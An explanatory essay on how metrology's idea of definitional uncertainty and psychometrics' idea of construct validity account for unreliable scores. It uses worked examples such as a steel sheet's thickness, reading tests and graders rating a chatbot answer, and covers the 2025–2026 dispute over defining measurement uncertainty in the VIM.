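# Definitional uncertainty and construct validity: two accounts of what makes a score unreliable

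## What can go wrong when something is given a score?

A measurement gives a value to a property of an object, such as 21 degrees to the temperature of a room, 600 points to a pupil's reading ability, or "harmful" to a chatbot's answer. Metrology, which grew out of physics and engineering, and psychometrics, which grew out of psychology and education, both study how far we can trust such values. Each has its own account of why a score can be unreliable.

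In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. The chatbot names two and adds a joke. Two graders score the answer using the same rubric, a set of written scoring instructions. Under this rubric, graders should mark an answer as harmful if it could help someone cause injury. One grader marks the chatbot's answer as harmful and the other does not.

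The disagreement may be noise. Perhaps the first grader was tired or had just read something grim, and would mark the same answer harmless on another day.

Perhaps, though, the first grader is judging the wrong thing. The joke about poison gas grates on the grader, who marks down the tone while believing that the mark is about harm. The grader would reach the same verdict on every rereading, but would reverse it if someone removed the joke and left every fact in place.

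A score can also be unreliable because what it is meant to measure isn't fully defined. Both graders may be attentive, consistent and unaffected by jokes, and still disagree because the rubric leaves the case open. The chatbot's answer helps a parent keep two bottles apart, but it could also help a poisoner combine their contents. The rubric doesn't specify whether to consider the likely reader or the worst one. Either mark is a correct use of the rubric, so reading more carefully would not make the graders agree.

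The same problems affect physical measurements as well as scores for chatbots or matters of opinion. If a thermometer's reading drifts between 20.8 and 21.2 degrees as draughts come and go in a room, the variation is noise. If the thermometer hangs on a cold outside wall, it has the wrong target, because it responds partly to the wall and only partly to the air. Human skin does worse, since what people feel as warmth is a blend of air temperature, humidity and wind speed, as Mari, Wilson and Maul (2023) point out in *Measurement Across the Sciences*. Even a perfect thermometer might show 19 degrees by the floor and 23 under the ceiling, and both readings would be right. The phrase "the temperature of the room" wrongly implies that the room is equally warm throughout, and a better thermometer would only show the difference more clearly.

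A pupil's reading test can fail in the same ways. The pupil's guesses may be luckier on Monday than on Thursday. Or the pupil may sit the test beside a noisy corridor, so that the score reflects comprehension amid distraction when the school wanted to measure comprehension in good conditions. The target may also be unsettled. Mari and colleagues note that the term "reading comprehension ability" leaves open whether speed counts, whether the ability includes critical analysis of a text or just following what it says, and whether a blind pupil who listens to the passage through a text-to-speech program is still reading.

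Telling a wrong target from an unsettled one is hard, because we can say the first grader reacted to the wrong thing only if we already know what the right thing was. If the people who wrote the rubric meant flippancy about poison to count as harm, the grader who disliked the joke was right. Noise is easier to establish, because anyone can ask a grader to score the same answer twice without first deciding what "harmful" means.

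### The vocabulary of measurement

Both fields can define a property as a feature by which people can compare objects, such as temperature or reading ability. The measurand is the property that a measurement is intended to measure, as someone defines it before measuring, such as the air temperature at head height in the middle of this room at noon. The instrument is whatever interacts with the object and changes in response, such as a thermometer, a printed test or a grader. The indication is what the instrument directly shows, such as the height of the liquid in an alcohol thermometer or the pattern of right and wrong answers on a reading test. An indication is not yet a value of the measurand, which in these examples would be a temperature or a level of reading ability.

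The International Vocabulary of Metrology, the field's standard dictionary, defines calibration as an operation in two steps. IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022) reproduces this definition for laboratories. First, a technician applies the instrument to standards whose values and uncertainties are known, and records the indications. The technician then uses that record to turn new indications into results.

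Reading is difficult to measure from the first step. In 1916 Frederick Kelly published one of the earliest reading tests. One question describes someone holding red, green and yellow papers who puts the red and green ones on a chair, and the pupil must name the colour still in hand. Counting the right answers gives a total, but that total means something only for that set of questions. A traditional remedy is to give the test to a representative sample of, say, five-year-olds, then set their average at 500 and the standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average) at 100. A pupil with 600 points is then one standard deviation above the average. The score is relative to other children, not to a known amount of reading ability. Mari and colleagues concede that most psychological testing has no equivalent of the manufacturer's laboratory, where technicians know the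 true input and can check the instrument against it.

In the traditional account, error is the difference between the measured value and the true value. Random error varies from one repetition to the next, and averaging reduces it. If single readings of a thermometer have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n* independent readings has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*. When *s* is 0.2 degrees, averaging sixteen readings reduces it to 0.05. Systematic error stays the same across repetitions, so averaging doesn't reduce it. If the cold wall lowers every reading by one degree, the average of sixteen readings will be precise but about one degree too low. Detecting this error requires a different, independently calibrated instrument, because the readings alone don't reveal it.

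Noise is another name for random error. A wrong target often produces systematic error, but systematic error can also occur when the target is right. A thermometer with a misprinted scale responds only to the air temperature, but every reading is off by a degree. Similarly, a grader may consider only harm but be too strict throughout. These calibration errors are comparatively easy to fix, because one correction to the scale fixes every reading. No such correction works for a grader who reacts to jokes, because only some answers contain them.

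The idea of error is hard to apply when a definition is loose. If the definition allows both 19 and 23 degrees, there is no single true value to compare a result with. This is one reason metrologists now prefer to speak of measurement uncertainty, which describes how widely the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand are spread. In *The quality of measurement results in terms of the structural features*, Maul, Mari and colleagues write that errors generate uncertainty, but that uncertainty also has other sources. Their example is definitional uncertainty, the metrologist's name for the doubt that a loose definition leaves. They also argue that measurement earns public trust because people can find out how far to rely on a result, even when they can't rely on it very far.

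Psychometricians speak more often of reliability, the consistency of scores when someone repeats the measurement. Mari and colleagues equate it with what metrologists call precision. Psychometricians usually express it as a coefficient between 0 and 1, which they estimate by comparing questions within one test, giving the test again, or comparing graders. The choice of method affects which errors in the chatbot's score show up. If the same grader rereads the answer after forgetting the first verdict, the comparison picks up little besides noise. When two graders differ, the coefficient falls whether the cause is noise, one grader's dislike of jokes or a gap in the rubric. If both graders dislike jokes, they will agree and the coefficient will be high. Whether a consistent score reflects the intended property is a separate question, which psychologists discuss as construct validity.

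One more term comes from psychometrics. Nobody can look at reading ability directly, so psychometricians often treat it as a latent variable, a quantity that a statistical model infers from behaviour. Mari and colleagues explain the idea with an odd sort of thermometer that can only show whether the temperature has reached a fixed threshold. One such device is of little use. A row of them with rising thresholds is much better: if the one set at 20 degrees responds and the one set at 22 does not, the temperature lies in between. A test question resembles one of these devices with a blurred threshold. In the Rasch model, one of the simplest models of this kind, a pupil with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

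P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

A pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly, and one extra unit of ability raises that chance to about 73 per cent. The psychometrician estimates the pupil's ability, θ, from the whole pattern of answers.

A model can yield a θ for everyone even if no single ability lies behind the answers. Robert Mislevy, an educational measurement specialist who wrote a foreword to the book, observes that total scores will rank people either way. He gives the example of a passage about a dog walking down a road. Readers who know dogs as pets will understand it differently from readers who know them as dangerous animals, so a question about it can be easy for one group and hard for the other, but the model assigns it the same difficulty for everyone.

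### Two fields that grew up apart

Psychometrics began by borrowing from the physical sciences. In 1860 Gustav Fechner looked for laws connecting physical quantities, such as weight, with the sensations they produce, hoping to measure the sensations too. Francis Edgeworth in the 1880s and Charles Spearman in the 1900s applied astronomers' statistical methods to examinations and mental tests. This work led to the formula O = T + E, where the observed score (O) is the true score (T) plus an error (E). This notion of error was taken almost unchanged from metrology.

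Some physical scientists objected. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to examine psychologists' claims to measure sensation, and its final report of 1940 included the verdict that calling such procedures measurement "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse". *Four Bad Habits of Modern Psychologists* recounts that the psychologist S. S. Stevens replied in 1946 by redefining measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects according to a rule. McGrane (2015), in *Stevens' forgotten crossroads*, adds that physicists were themselves divided among three traditions of thinking about measurement, which gave Stevens both an opportunity and a rationale for the change. The new definition let psychologists continue their work, but an explicit rule can have nothing to do with the property in question, so a grader who marks every joke as harmful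 would count as measuring.

Training then kept the fields apart. In *On the philosophical foundations of psychological measurement*, Maul, Irribarra and Wilson (2016) report that most specialists in educational and psychological measurement they have met do not know the metrology literature, and that those who do tend to dismiss it. They base this on experience, not a survey, but they also cite the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who reviewed the standard handbook *Educational Measurement* and found no discussion of what measurement might mean. Metrologists wrote their vocabulary for physics, chemistry, laboratory medicine, biology and engineering, and left out psychology. Mari, Wilson and Maul admit that each of them was once unaware that the other field existed.

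The contact that led to their book began when Luca Mari, an engineer and philosopher of measurement in Italy, asked Mark Wilson, a psychometrician at Berkeley, to give a keynote lecture at a 2011 symposium in Jena. The symposium was held by the International Measurement Confederation (IMEKO), a body of measurement scientists and engineers. According to *On the IMEKO 2013 Joint Symposium in Genoa, Italy*, Wilson in return brought Mari to a meeting of the Psychometric Society in Nebraska, where Mari taught a workshop on metrology. In August 2016 three of IMEKO's technical committees met at Berkeley for "Metrology Across the Sciences: Wishful Thinking?", the first joint symposium hosted by psychometricians. Wilson and William Fisher edited the proceedings for IMEKO (2016). Five months later Mari returned to Berkeley to give a talk titled *Can there be a metrology for psychometricians?* (2017).

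*Measurement Across the Sciences* (2021), by Mari, Wilson and Andrew Maul, sets out one system of concepts that applies to both temperature and reading ability. The second edition (2023), which is free to read online, explains more fully how the property someone means to measure can differ from the one the instrument responds to.

*Statistics is not measurement* rejects proposals to widen the definition of measurement for psychology, including the one by Mari and colleagues, because using one label for unlike procedures hides differences in how the sciences produce their data. This is a strong objection to calling a reading score a measurement just to make it seem as trustworthy as a thermometer reading. It is weaker against comparing their faults, because a grader's verdict can be inconsistent, be swayed by the tone of an answer or depend on something the rubric leaves out, whether or not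 anyone calls it a measurement.

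## What is definitional uncertainty, and how large can it be?

Metrologists treat an imprecise definition of the quantity being measured (the measurand) as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside unsteady readings and poor calibration. The third edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM, 2008) defines definitional uncertainty in entry 2.27 as the component of measurement uncertainty that results from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". For example, "the temperature of the room" doesn't specify where in the room or at what time.

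According to the notes to this entry, definitional uncertainty is the lowest uncertainty achievable in practice for any measurement of that measurand, and changing the detail of the definition changes this minimum. The notes also give an older name, "intrinsic uncertainty", from section D.3.4 of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), the manual laboratories use to calculate and report uncertainty. The GUM advises anyone who needs an uncertainty below this minimum to define the measurand more completely.

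Better instruments can't reduce the uncertainty below this minimum, because an instrument can only supply information about the object, and the missing information is about what someone meant to measure. Averaging many readings doesn't help either, unless the quantity is defined as an average.

Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) say in *What is measurement uncertainty?* that most measurands in daily life have some definitional uncertainty. Whether it matters depends on what metrologists call the target uncertainty, the largest uncertainty acceptable for the intended use. A family deciding whether to light the fire can accept an uncertainty of two degrees. If the definitional uncertainty is larger than the target, buying a better instrument is a waste of money until someone rewrites the definition.

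### A sheet of uneven thickness

The GUM uses the thickness of a sheet of material to illustrate the problem. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a steel sheet is 1.00 mm thick at one edge and 1.06 mm at the other, and every thickness in between is equally common. The measurand is "the thickness of the sheet".

Metrologists express each source of uncertainty as a standard uncertainty, which means as a standard deviation. For values spread evenly over a range of width *w*, the standard deviation is *w*/√12. The definitional part is therefore

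u = 0.06 / √12 ≈ 0.0173 mm.

The technician measures the sheet with a micrometer, a gauge whose jaws close on the metal, and the micrometer has a standard uncertainty of 0.002 mm. When the sources are independent of one another, the GUM's method is to square them, add the squares and take the square root:

u_c = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²).

Here that gives √(0.0173² + 0.002²), or 0.0174 mm. The micrometer has added almost nothing.

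Now the laboratory buys a micrometer that is ten times better, with a standard uncertainty of 0.0002 mm. The total uncertainty falls from 0.0174 to 0.0173 mm, which is less than 1 per cent. Because the uncertainties are squared before they are added, a source one tenth the size of the largest raises the total by only half a per cent, so reducing the smaller source barely changes the total.

Rewriting the definition costs less than a better micrometer and reduces the total uncertainty far more. If the measurand is "the thickness at the marked point", and the thickness varies by 0.0005 mm across the width of the mark, the definitional part shrinks to about 0.00014 mm and the total, with the original micrometer, to 0.0020 mm. The better micrometer is then worth having, because it would bring the total down to about 0.00025 mm.

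The laboratory could also define the measurand as the average thickness of the whole sheet. That quantity has a single value too, and the unevenness becomes a source of sampling error. If the technician measures at 25 places chosen at random, the unevenness contributes 0.0173/√25, or 0.0035 mm, to the uncertainty of the average. If the micrometer's uncertainty of 0.002 mm comes from its calibration, so that the error is the same in every reading, the total uncertainty is 0.0040 mm. Measuring at 100 places would reduce it to 0.0026 mm.

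The sheet, the micrometer and the 25 readings are the same under both definitions. Under the loose definition, the scatter in the readings shows a definitional uncertainty that further readings will not reduce. If the definition specifies an average, the same scatter is ordinary random error. To tell the two apart, one has to look at the definition rather than the readings. The same is true when two graders disagree about a chatbot's answer.

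Lowering the uncertainty can mean measuring the wrong quantity. A buyer who wants to slide the sheet into a slot 1.05 mm wide needs to know its greatest thickness. Even if the thickness at the mark is 1.01 mm, with an uncertainty of 0.00025 mm, the sheet could still jam because it is thicker elsewhere. Whether to use the thickness at the mark, the average or the maximum depends on what the buyer wants to do with the sheet, not on the micrometer.

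The definition of the marked point still leaves out the temperature. Steel expands by roughly 12 millionths of its length per degree, so a difference of ten degrees changes the thickness by about 0.00012 mm. That was too small to notice when the total uncertainty was 0.0174 mm, but it is more than half the uncertainty of the better micrometer. The laboratory can add "at 20 degrees" to the definition. Temperature is then an influence property, which is a property other than the measurand that also affects what the instrument shows. If the workshop is at 25 degrees, the technician can correct for the difference. Reducing the uncertainty further would require specifying something else the definition omits, perhaps how the sheet is supported.

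The size of definitional uncertainty depends on the range of values that the definition allows and on how those values are distributed within it. The figure of 0.0173 mm assumed an even spread. If 1.03 mm were the most common thickness, and the proportion of the sheet at other thicknesses fell steadily to zero at the two extremes, the figure would be 0.012 mm. If half of the sheet were 1.00 mm thick and the other half 1.06 mm, it would be 0.03 mm, or half the range, which is the maximum possible. For the room, an even spread between 19 and 23 degrees gives about 1.2 degrees, more than twenty times the 0.05 degrees of random error that remained after averaging sixteen readings.

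The range of values a definition allows can be as wide as the whole scale. If the only labels are "harmful" and "harmless", a rubric that lets a careful grader mark the same answer either way allows every value on the scale. The measurement may then be flawless, but the reader learns only that the rubric doesn't settle whether the answer is harmful.

### Definitional uncertainty in the budget

An uncertainty budget is a metrologist's list of the sources of uncertainty in a measurement, with the size of each and the combined uncertainty. Mari, Wilson and Maul distinguish five sources: the definition of the measurand, the definition of the unit, the calibration of the instrument, the instrument itself, and its interaction with the object. The table applies their list to the steel sheet and divides the original micrometer's 0.002 mm among the last three sources. The figures, in millimetres,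 are again invented.

| Source | In this example | "The thickness of the sheet" | "The thickness at the marked point" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the measurand | Thickness differs from place to place | 0.0173 | 0.00014 |
| Definition of the unit | The metre | Negligible | Negligible |
| Calibration | Doubt about the reference blocks | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Instrument | Readings vary under constant conditions | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
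| Interaction | The jaws squeeze the metal | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Combined | | 0.0174 | 0.0020 |

The measurand accounts for nearly 99 per cent of the sum of squares with the loose definition, but about half a per cent with the marked point. In the second case, improving the instrument would be the sensible next step.

The unit adds negligible uncertainty here because the metre is defined by a fixed value for the speed of light. Other units are less certain. For example, if 100 points on a reading scale is the standard deviation of a sample of five-year-olds, the size of a point depends on which children the testers happened to sample.

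Mari, Wilson and Maul admit that it is unclear whether definitional uncertainty is a component of the total uncertainty or its lower bound. The VIM entry uses the word "component" in its definition and "minimum" in its note. The choice hardly matters for the sheet and the micrometer, because a component of 0.0173 mm gives a total of 0.0174 mm, while a lower bound of 0.0173 mm allows a total of 0.0173 mm. But suppose the technician has only a crude gauge, with its own uncertainty of 0.0173 mm. If definitional uncertainty is a component, the total rises to 0.0245 mm. If it is only a lower bound, the total can stay at 0.0173 mm, because the gauge's uncertainty already meets that bound.

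The root-sum-of-squares formula treats each source of uncertainty as a random quantity. That suits the micrometer's error, which has a definite but unknown value. The loose definition involves no such unknown value, because the sheet has every thickness from 1.00 to 1.06 mm and none of them is the one true thickness. Treating the range as a probability distribution is a convention that makes the arithmetic possible. A buyer might learn more from a report that the sheet's thickness runs from 1.00 to 1.06 mm, with each end known to about 0.002 mm, than from the single combined uncertainty of 0.0174 mm.

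They also admit that no general technique for quantifying definitional uncertainty is known. The sheet is an easy case because the definition leaves out only where to measure, and a technician can measure at every place and see how much the answer changes. With a property such as reading ability, someone would first have to identify the missing details.

### Is uncertainty a doubt about the true value?

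This arithmetic relies on a particular definition of uncertainty. The GUM formally defined it in 1993 as a parameter that characterises the dispersion of the values "that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand". The VIM's definition is nearly the same. Anyone can reasonably attribute 1.00 mm or 1.06 mm to "the thickness of the sheet", so the sheet's unevenness counts towards the uncertainty under this definition.

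In 2023 the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), through which eight international organisations maintain the GUM and the VIM, published GUM-1, a new introduction to the GUM. It describes measurement uncertainty as "doubt about the true value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, adopted GUM-1 as a guide of their own (ISO/IEC, 2024). The wording goes back to a 2015 manual that the statistician Antonio Possolo wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Measurement uncertainty redefined* (Possolo, 2025) traces the definition from that manual to the current proposal.

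The sentence proposed for the fourth edition of the VIM is almost the same. It omits the word "true" but still refers to a single value. According to *Background to the JCGM webinar on the definition of Measurement Uncertainty*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), the drafters omitted "true" only because they regard it as redundant.

Walter Bich, who leads the JCGM's working group on the GUM, proposed the change in a 2023 paper and defended it at a public webinar in July 2025. In *Measurement uncertainty*, Bich (2025) first complains that the existing definition is hard to tell apart from that of standard uncertainty, which is only one way of expressing uncertainty numerically. The GUM uses the same word for the concept and for its numerical expressions, and calling the concept "doubt" would separate them.

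Bich also considers a single parameter too narrow for modern measurements. Some produce several related values, and their uncertainty takes the form of a covariance matrix, a table that shows how far each value may be off and how the errors vary together. Others produce categories, which have no standard deviation. Doubt applies to both, and Bich mentions classification by AI systems as one use. Laboratories would still calculate standard uncertainties as they do now.

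Bich points out that estimation theory, the branch of statistics laboratories use to process their data, needs a true value. Bich concedes that its uniqueness is controversial, and responds with a clause from the GUM's statement of scope. Under that clause, when a phenomenon is a distribution of values, or depends on something such as time, the measurands are the quantities that describe the distribution or the dependence. For the sheet, this would mean measuring an average of 1.03 mm and a standard deviation of 0.0173 mm instead of "the thickness". Each of these quantities has one value, and the 0.0173 mm, previously an uncertainty, becomes a result.

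Mari, Brown and their four co-authors, all members of the JCGM's other working group, which maintains the VIM, replied in their own names. They object, among other things, that the change turns a mathematical entity into a psychological one, and they ask whether metrologists should now write their uncertainty budgets as lists of doubts for a psychologist to analyse. This is their weakest objection, because the GUM also explains the word "uncertainty" as doubt, and the notes to the proposed definition keep the probability distributions and standard uncertainties that laboratories already use.

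They are more persuasive about the true value. They argue that the GUM deliberately avoided it by referring to values that people attribute, which leaves metrologists free to believe in true values or not. They agree that the parameters of a statistical model have true values, but we measure properties of actual objects. The Rasch model gives each pupil one ability parameter θ, so θ has one true value in the model, but this isn't evidence that the actual pupil has a single true ability.

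Their third objection is that "the value" restricts measurement uncertainty to measurands with exactly one value, and so to those whose definitional uncertainty is zero. Suppose a technician has measured the steel sheet everywhere with a perfect micrometer, so that no doubt about the sheet remains. Under the old definition, the uncertainty of "the thickness of the sheet" is still 0.0173 mm, because people can still reasonably attribute any value in the range to it. Under the new definition, it is hard to say what the remaining doubt would be about, since the thickness has no single value. It may not be doubt about what the customer meant either, because the customer may not have meant anything more exact.

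Bich's answer, to measure the average and the spread, works when the person asking is satisfied with those two numbers. Mari, Brown and colleagues reply that people don't usually define everyday measurands to have one true value, and that it isn't usually appropriate to make them do so for the sake of a statistical theory. They think metrologists should adapt the mathematics to the measurands. It seems right that a definition of uncertainty should cover the loosely defined measurands people actually use, including those they ought to define more tightly. A laboratory that reports only single-valued quantities can't use its uncertainty budget to warn a customer that the request was vague.

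Both sides find the term "parameter" too narrow. Mari, Brown and colleagues would replace it with "mathematical entity" and keep the dispersion of attributable values, which might address Bich's concern about related values while still allowing for loose definitions. Categories are harder to handle, for example when a rubric allows both "harmful" and "harmless". Describing uncertainty as doubt works for categories but seems to require one right answer. A dispersion of attributable values allows two right answers but needs a version that works without numbers.

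### What happened to the proposal in 2026

Before the webinar, BIPM's background paper described the new definition as a consensus of the two working groups. That consensus did not hold, and according to the minutes in JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the groups agreed on ten related entries for the new VIM but not on the entry for measurement uncertainty itself.

The minutes record about 900 people at the webinar, while BIPM's *Webinar explores future definition of ‘measurement uncertainty’* (2025) reports more than 2,000 across Zoom, YouTube and LinkedIn. About 450 attendees answered two questions. Two thirds favoured including the new definition, and half wanted more justification before forming an opinion, so at least a sixth must have said yes to both. Charles Ehrlich, who leads the VIM group, took this overlap as a sign that the questions had confused some people. A significant number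 of the group's members felt that the webinar had presented the issue one-sidedly, which prompted the paper by Mari, Brown and colleagues. The poll shows some sympathy for the change, but it is weak evidence of what the respondents would have thought after hearing the objections.

The VIM group kept the existing definition in its draft because, as BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* records, the new one had not won wide agreement. The draft therefore retains the word "parameter", which both sides consider too narrow. In January 2026 the JCGM decided to send the draft to its member organisations for a vote, with six months to reply. Members can still suggest editorial changes, but the JCGM will hold substantive technical comments for a later edition.

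The voting draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), lists "definitional measurement uncertainty" as entry 3.2, directly after measurement uncertainty. Had the proposal gone through, the entry for measurement uncertainty would have assumed a single value, and the entry after it would have described what happens when there isn't one. The draft also has a new chapter on nominal properties, which sort things into categories without ranking them, and an entry for "examination uncertainty", the corresponding doubt about a category. For that entry, the VIM group waited for a decision on measurement uncertainty and in the end kept a definition from an earlier vocabulary for clinical laboratories.

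The ISO and IEC ballot ran from 21 April to 14 July 2026, and BIPM's *JCGM-WG2:VIM* (2026) lists a meeting of the VIM group for 7 to 11 December. Approval of the draft would not settle the dispute, because GUM-1 would still contain the other definition, and GUM-1 is widely read. In 2025 it had 11,241 downloads from the website of the International Organization of Legal Metrology, a JCGM member, compared with 4,895 for the original GUM and 2,619 for the VIM.

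## What is construct validity, and what counts as evidence for it?

A construct is a property that psychologists infer from behaviour, such as reading ability. Construct validity is how far evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a reflection of the intended construct. Psychologists can't check a reading test against a pupil whose reading ability is already known, so they have to argue from indirect evidence that the score reflects it.

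That is a common definition, but psychologists have argued about it since the 1950s. Some hold that validity is a property of the test, just as responding to temperature is a property of a thermometer. Others apply it to the conclusions people draw from the scores, or to the decisions they base on them.

### Validity as a correlation

In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley stated the basic idea that a valid test measures what it is supposed to measure. This definition doesn't include a way to check whether a test does so. Many testers chose an outcome that mattered to them, called it the criterion, and calculated its correlation with the test scores. A correlation is 0 when two sets of scores show no tendency to rise or fall together and 1 when they do so in perfect step. In 1946 J. P. Guilford went so far as to write that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates".

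If people who are quick at a puzzle with wooden blocks also turn out to be good at a job, an employer can hire by the puzzle without caring what it measures. But anyone who wants to validate a test of a personality trait this way needs a criterion that already measures the trait. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a psychologist who shows patients a figure made of dots, takes counting the dots as a sign of "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. One patient doesn't count the dots and seems easy-going, but the psychiatrist rates the patient as rigid, partly for straightening a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the disagreement is weak evidence against the test. If the psychiatrist's ratings were checked against a better criterion, someone would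 still have to show that the new criterion measures rigidity.

A test can also come to deserve more trust than the criterion first used to validate it. Alfred Binet's intelligence test first won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained of the child's stupidity, Cronbach and Meehl would believe the test and look for whatever had misled the teachers. Similarly, people first trusted thermometers because they roughly matched the feeling of warmth, and later trusted them more than the feeling. If validity were just agreement with the teachers, Binet's test could never have deserved more trust than the teachers' opinions.

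### A network of laws

Both authors had served on a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked out between 1950 and 1954 what testers should investigate before publishing a test. The committee kept correlation with a criterion as one kind of evidence for validity. It also recognised content validity, which a spelling test has if its words are a fair sample of those that pupils should know. It introduced construct validity for properties that no criterion or list of content fully defines.

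Suppose scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. We can use the scores to predict sweating without interpreting them. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations for the correlation, such as academic ambition. Suppose a psychologist then finds that the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

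These findings support the claim only because a theory of anxiety connects them. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, or system of laws. Each law connects observable things with one another, constructs with observable things, or constructs with one another. On this view, saying what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs. The tester uses the network to predict how scores will relate to other observations, and the test gains support when diverse predictions come true.

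The same correlation can count for or against a test's validity. High correlations among the questions support it only if the theory requires the questions to go together. Intelligence scores should rise with age among schoolchildren, but a question that correlated 0.95 with age would be suspect. Some of the best evidence comes from sources other than correlations, such as watching people take the test. An observer may discover, for example, that many of pupils' mistakes on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions.

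A tester can sometimes put rough limits on how much of a test's variance (the spread of its scores) the construct accounts for. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance that two measures share. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent (0.40²) of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, the tester can tentatively attribute at least 36 per cent (0.60²) of the variance to creativity. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 per cent, which is a wide range even in a favourable example.

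A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a bad one. Cronbach and Meehl describe the choice between repairing the test and repairing the theory as a gamble about where to put effort. They allow the test's developer to think "so much the worse for the theory", but warn that this leads to delusion unless the developer then uses a better theory. People who only want to use the test should treat the failure as a reason not to use it.

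The main difficulty is that psychologists rarely have a strong enough network. The paper's example is a personality scale for "psychopathic deviate" tendencies. High scorers included Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and nurses whose supervisors considered them unafraid of mental patients. A clinician who knew the scale could have guessed these results but would have struggled to state the laws behind the guesses. Researchers may also attach different networks to the same word. If one researcher counts only physical assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can lead the first to reject a test as invalid and the second to accept it. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers followed the advice to quantify validity with such networks, and that the validity of many popular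 measures is unknown as a result.

### Extroversion and dominance, each reported twice

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske offered a check that needs much less theory. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and compares all the correlations. Suppose 200 people fill in a questionnaire about how outgoing they are and how much they like to take charge, and a relative of each person answers the same questions about them.

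| | Extroversion, self | Dominance, self | Extroversion, family | Dominance, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extroversion, self | (0.88) | | | |
| Dominance, self | 0.35 | (0.85) | | |
| Extroversion, family | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.84) | |
| Dominance, family | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.32 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which should be the highest in the table because the trait and the method are both the same. The important figures are 0.60 and 0.55, which measure how far people and their relatives agree about extroversion and dominance respectively. These need to be high. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity.

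The other four correlations compare extroversion with dominance and should be lower, though not necessarily zero, since outgoing people may really be somewhat more dominant. A person's own report of extroversion should agree better with the family's report of extroversion (0.60) than with either the family's report of dominance (0.22) or the person's own report of dominance (0.35). The second condition is harder to meet, because someone who gives flattering answers on one questionnaire will probably do so on the other. Measures that meet both conditions have discriminant validity. With three or more traits, Campbell and Fiske also look for the same pattern of relations between traits whichever method the researcher uses.

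The table also shows roughly how much the method matters. Extroversion and dominance correlate 0.35 when both are self-reported, but only about 0.21 when the two reports come from different people. If the measures are about equally reliable, the difference of about 0.14 comes from using the same informant.

Now suppose that self-reports of extroversion and dominance had correlated 0.75 with each other and family reports of the two traits 0.72, while self-reports and family reports had correlated only 0.25 for extroversion and 0.24 for dominance. A researcher with only the self-reports would have seen two reliable scales and a strong link between the traits. The full table would show that the scores depend more on who fills in the questionnaire than on which trait it is about.

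Campbell and Fiske found that, in published results, different traits measured by the same method often correlated more strongly than the same trait measured by different methods. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, almost as high as the reliabilities of the two ratings (0.82 and 0.80). Their ratings of honesty correlated only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. Edward Thorndike had noticed a similarly high correlation in 1920, of 0.63, between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of the quality of their voices.

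Agreement between methods is good evidence only to the extent that the methods are independent. If relatives learned that someone is shy mainly by hearing the person say so, part of the 0.60 arises because both ratings rely on the person's own account. Even independent methods could agree because they measure the same wrong trait. Whether something counts as method or trait also depends on the tester's aim. A tendency to agree with any statement distorts the scores on one questionnaire but is what another is designed to measure. Researchers now usually fit statistical models to such tables. Marsh and colleagues, in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that the calculations often fail to reach a solution, that traits and methods are hard to tell apart, and that researchers have not agreed on which model to fit.

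### Messick and Kane: from the test to its use

Because there were several kinds of validity, a publisher could report whichever kind made a test look best. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, argued that these kinds were all evidence for one thing. In 1989 he defined validity as "an integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on scores (quoted in *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi, 2020).

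Messick grouped the ways a test can fail under two headings. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct. A reading test has this fault if pupils only have to find facts in a passage and never infer anything. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct makes scores differ, such as noise from a corridor, or a grader's dislike of jokes when the grader is supposed to be judging harm. Reducing one fault can increase the other. Multiple-choice questions remove differences between graders, but they make it hard to tell whether a pupil can explain a text. An essay covers more of the construct, but lets handwriting and the grader's mood affect the score.

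Messick also counted the consequences of testing as evidence, which is the most disputed part of this account. Harm counts against a test's validity if it results from one of the two faults. If pupils from one district score badly because the passages are full of words for farm machinery that they have never seen, the problem is with the test. If they score badly because their school taught them little reading, the scores may be correct, even if holding those pupils back a year is a bad decision.

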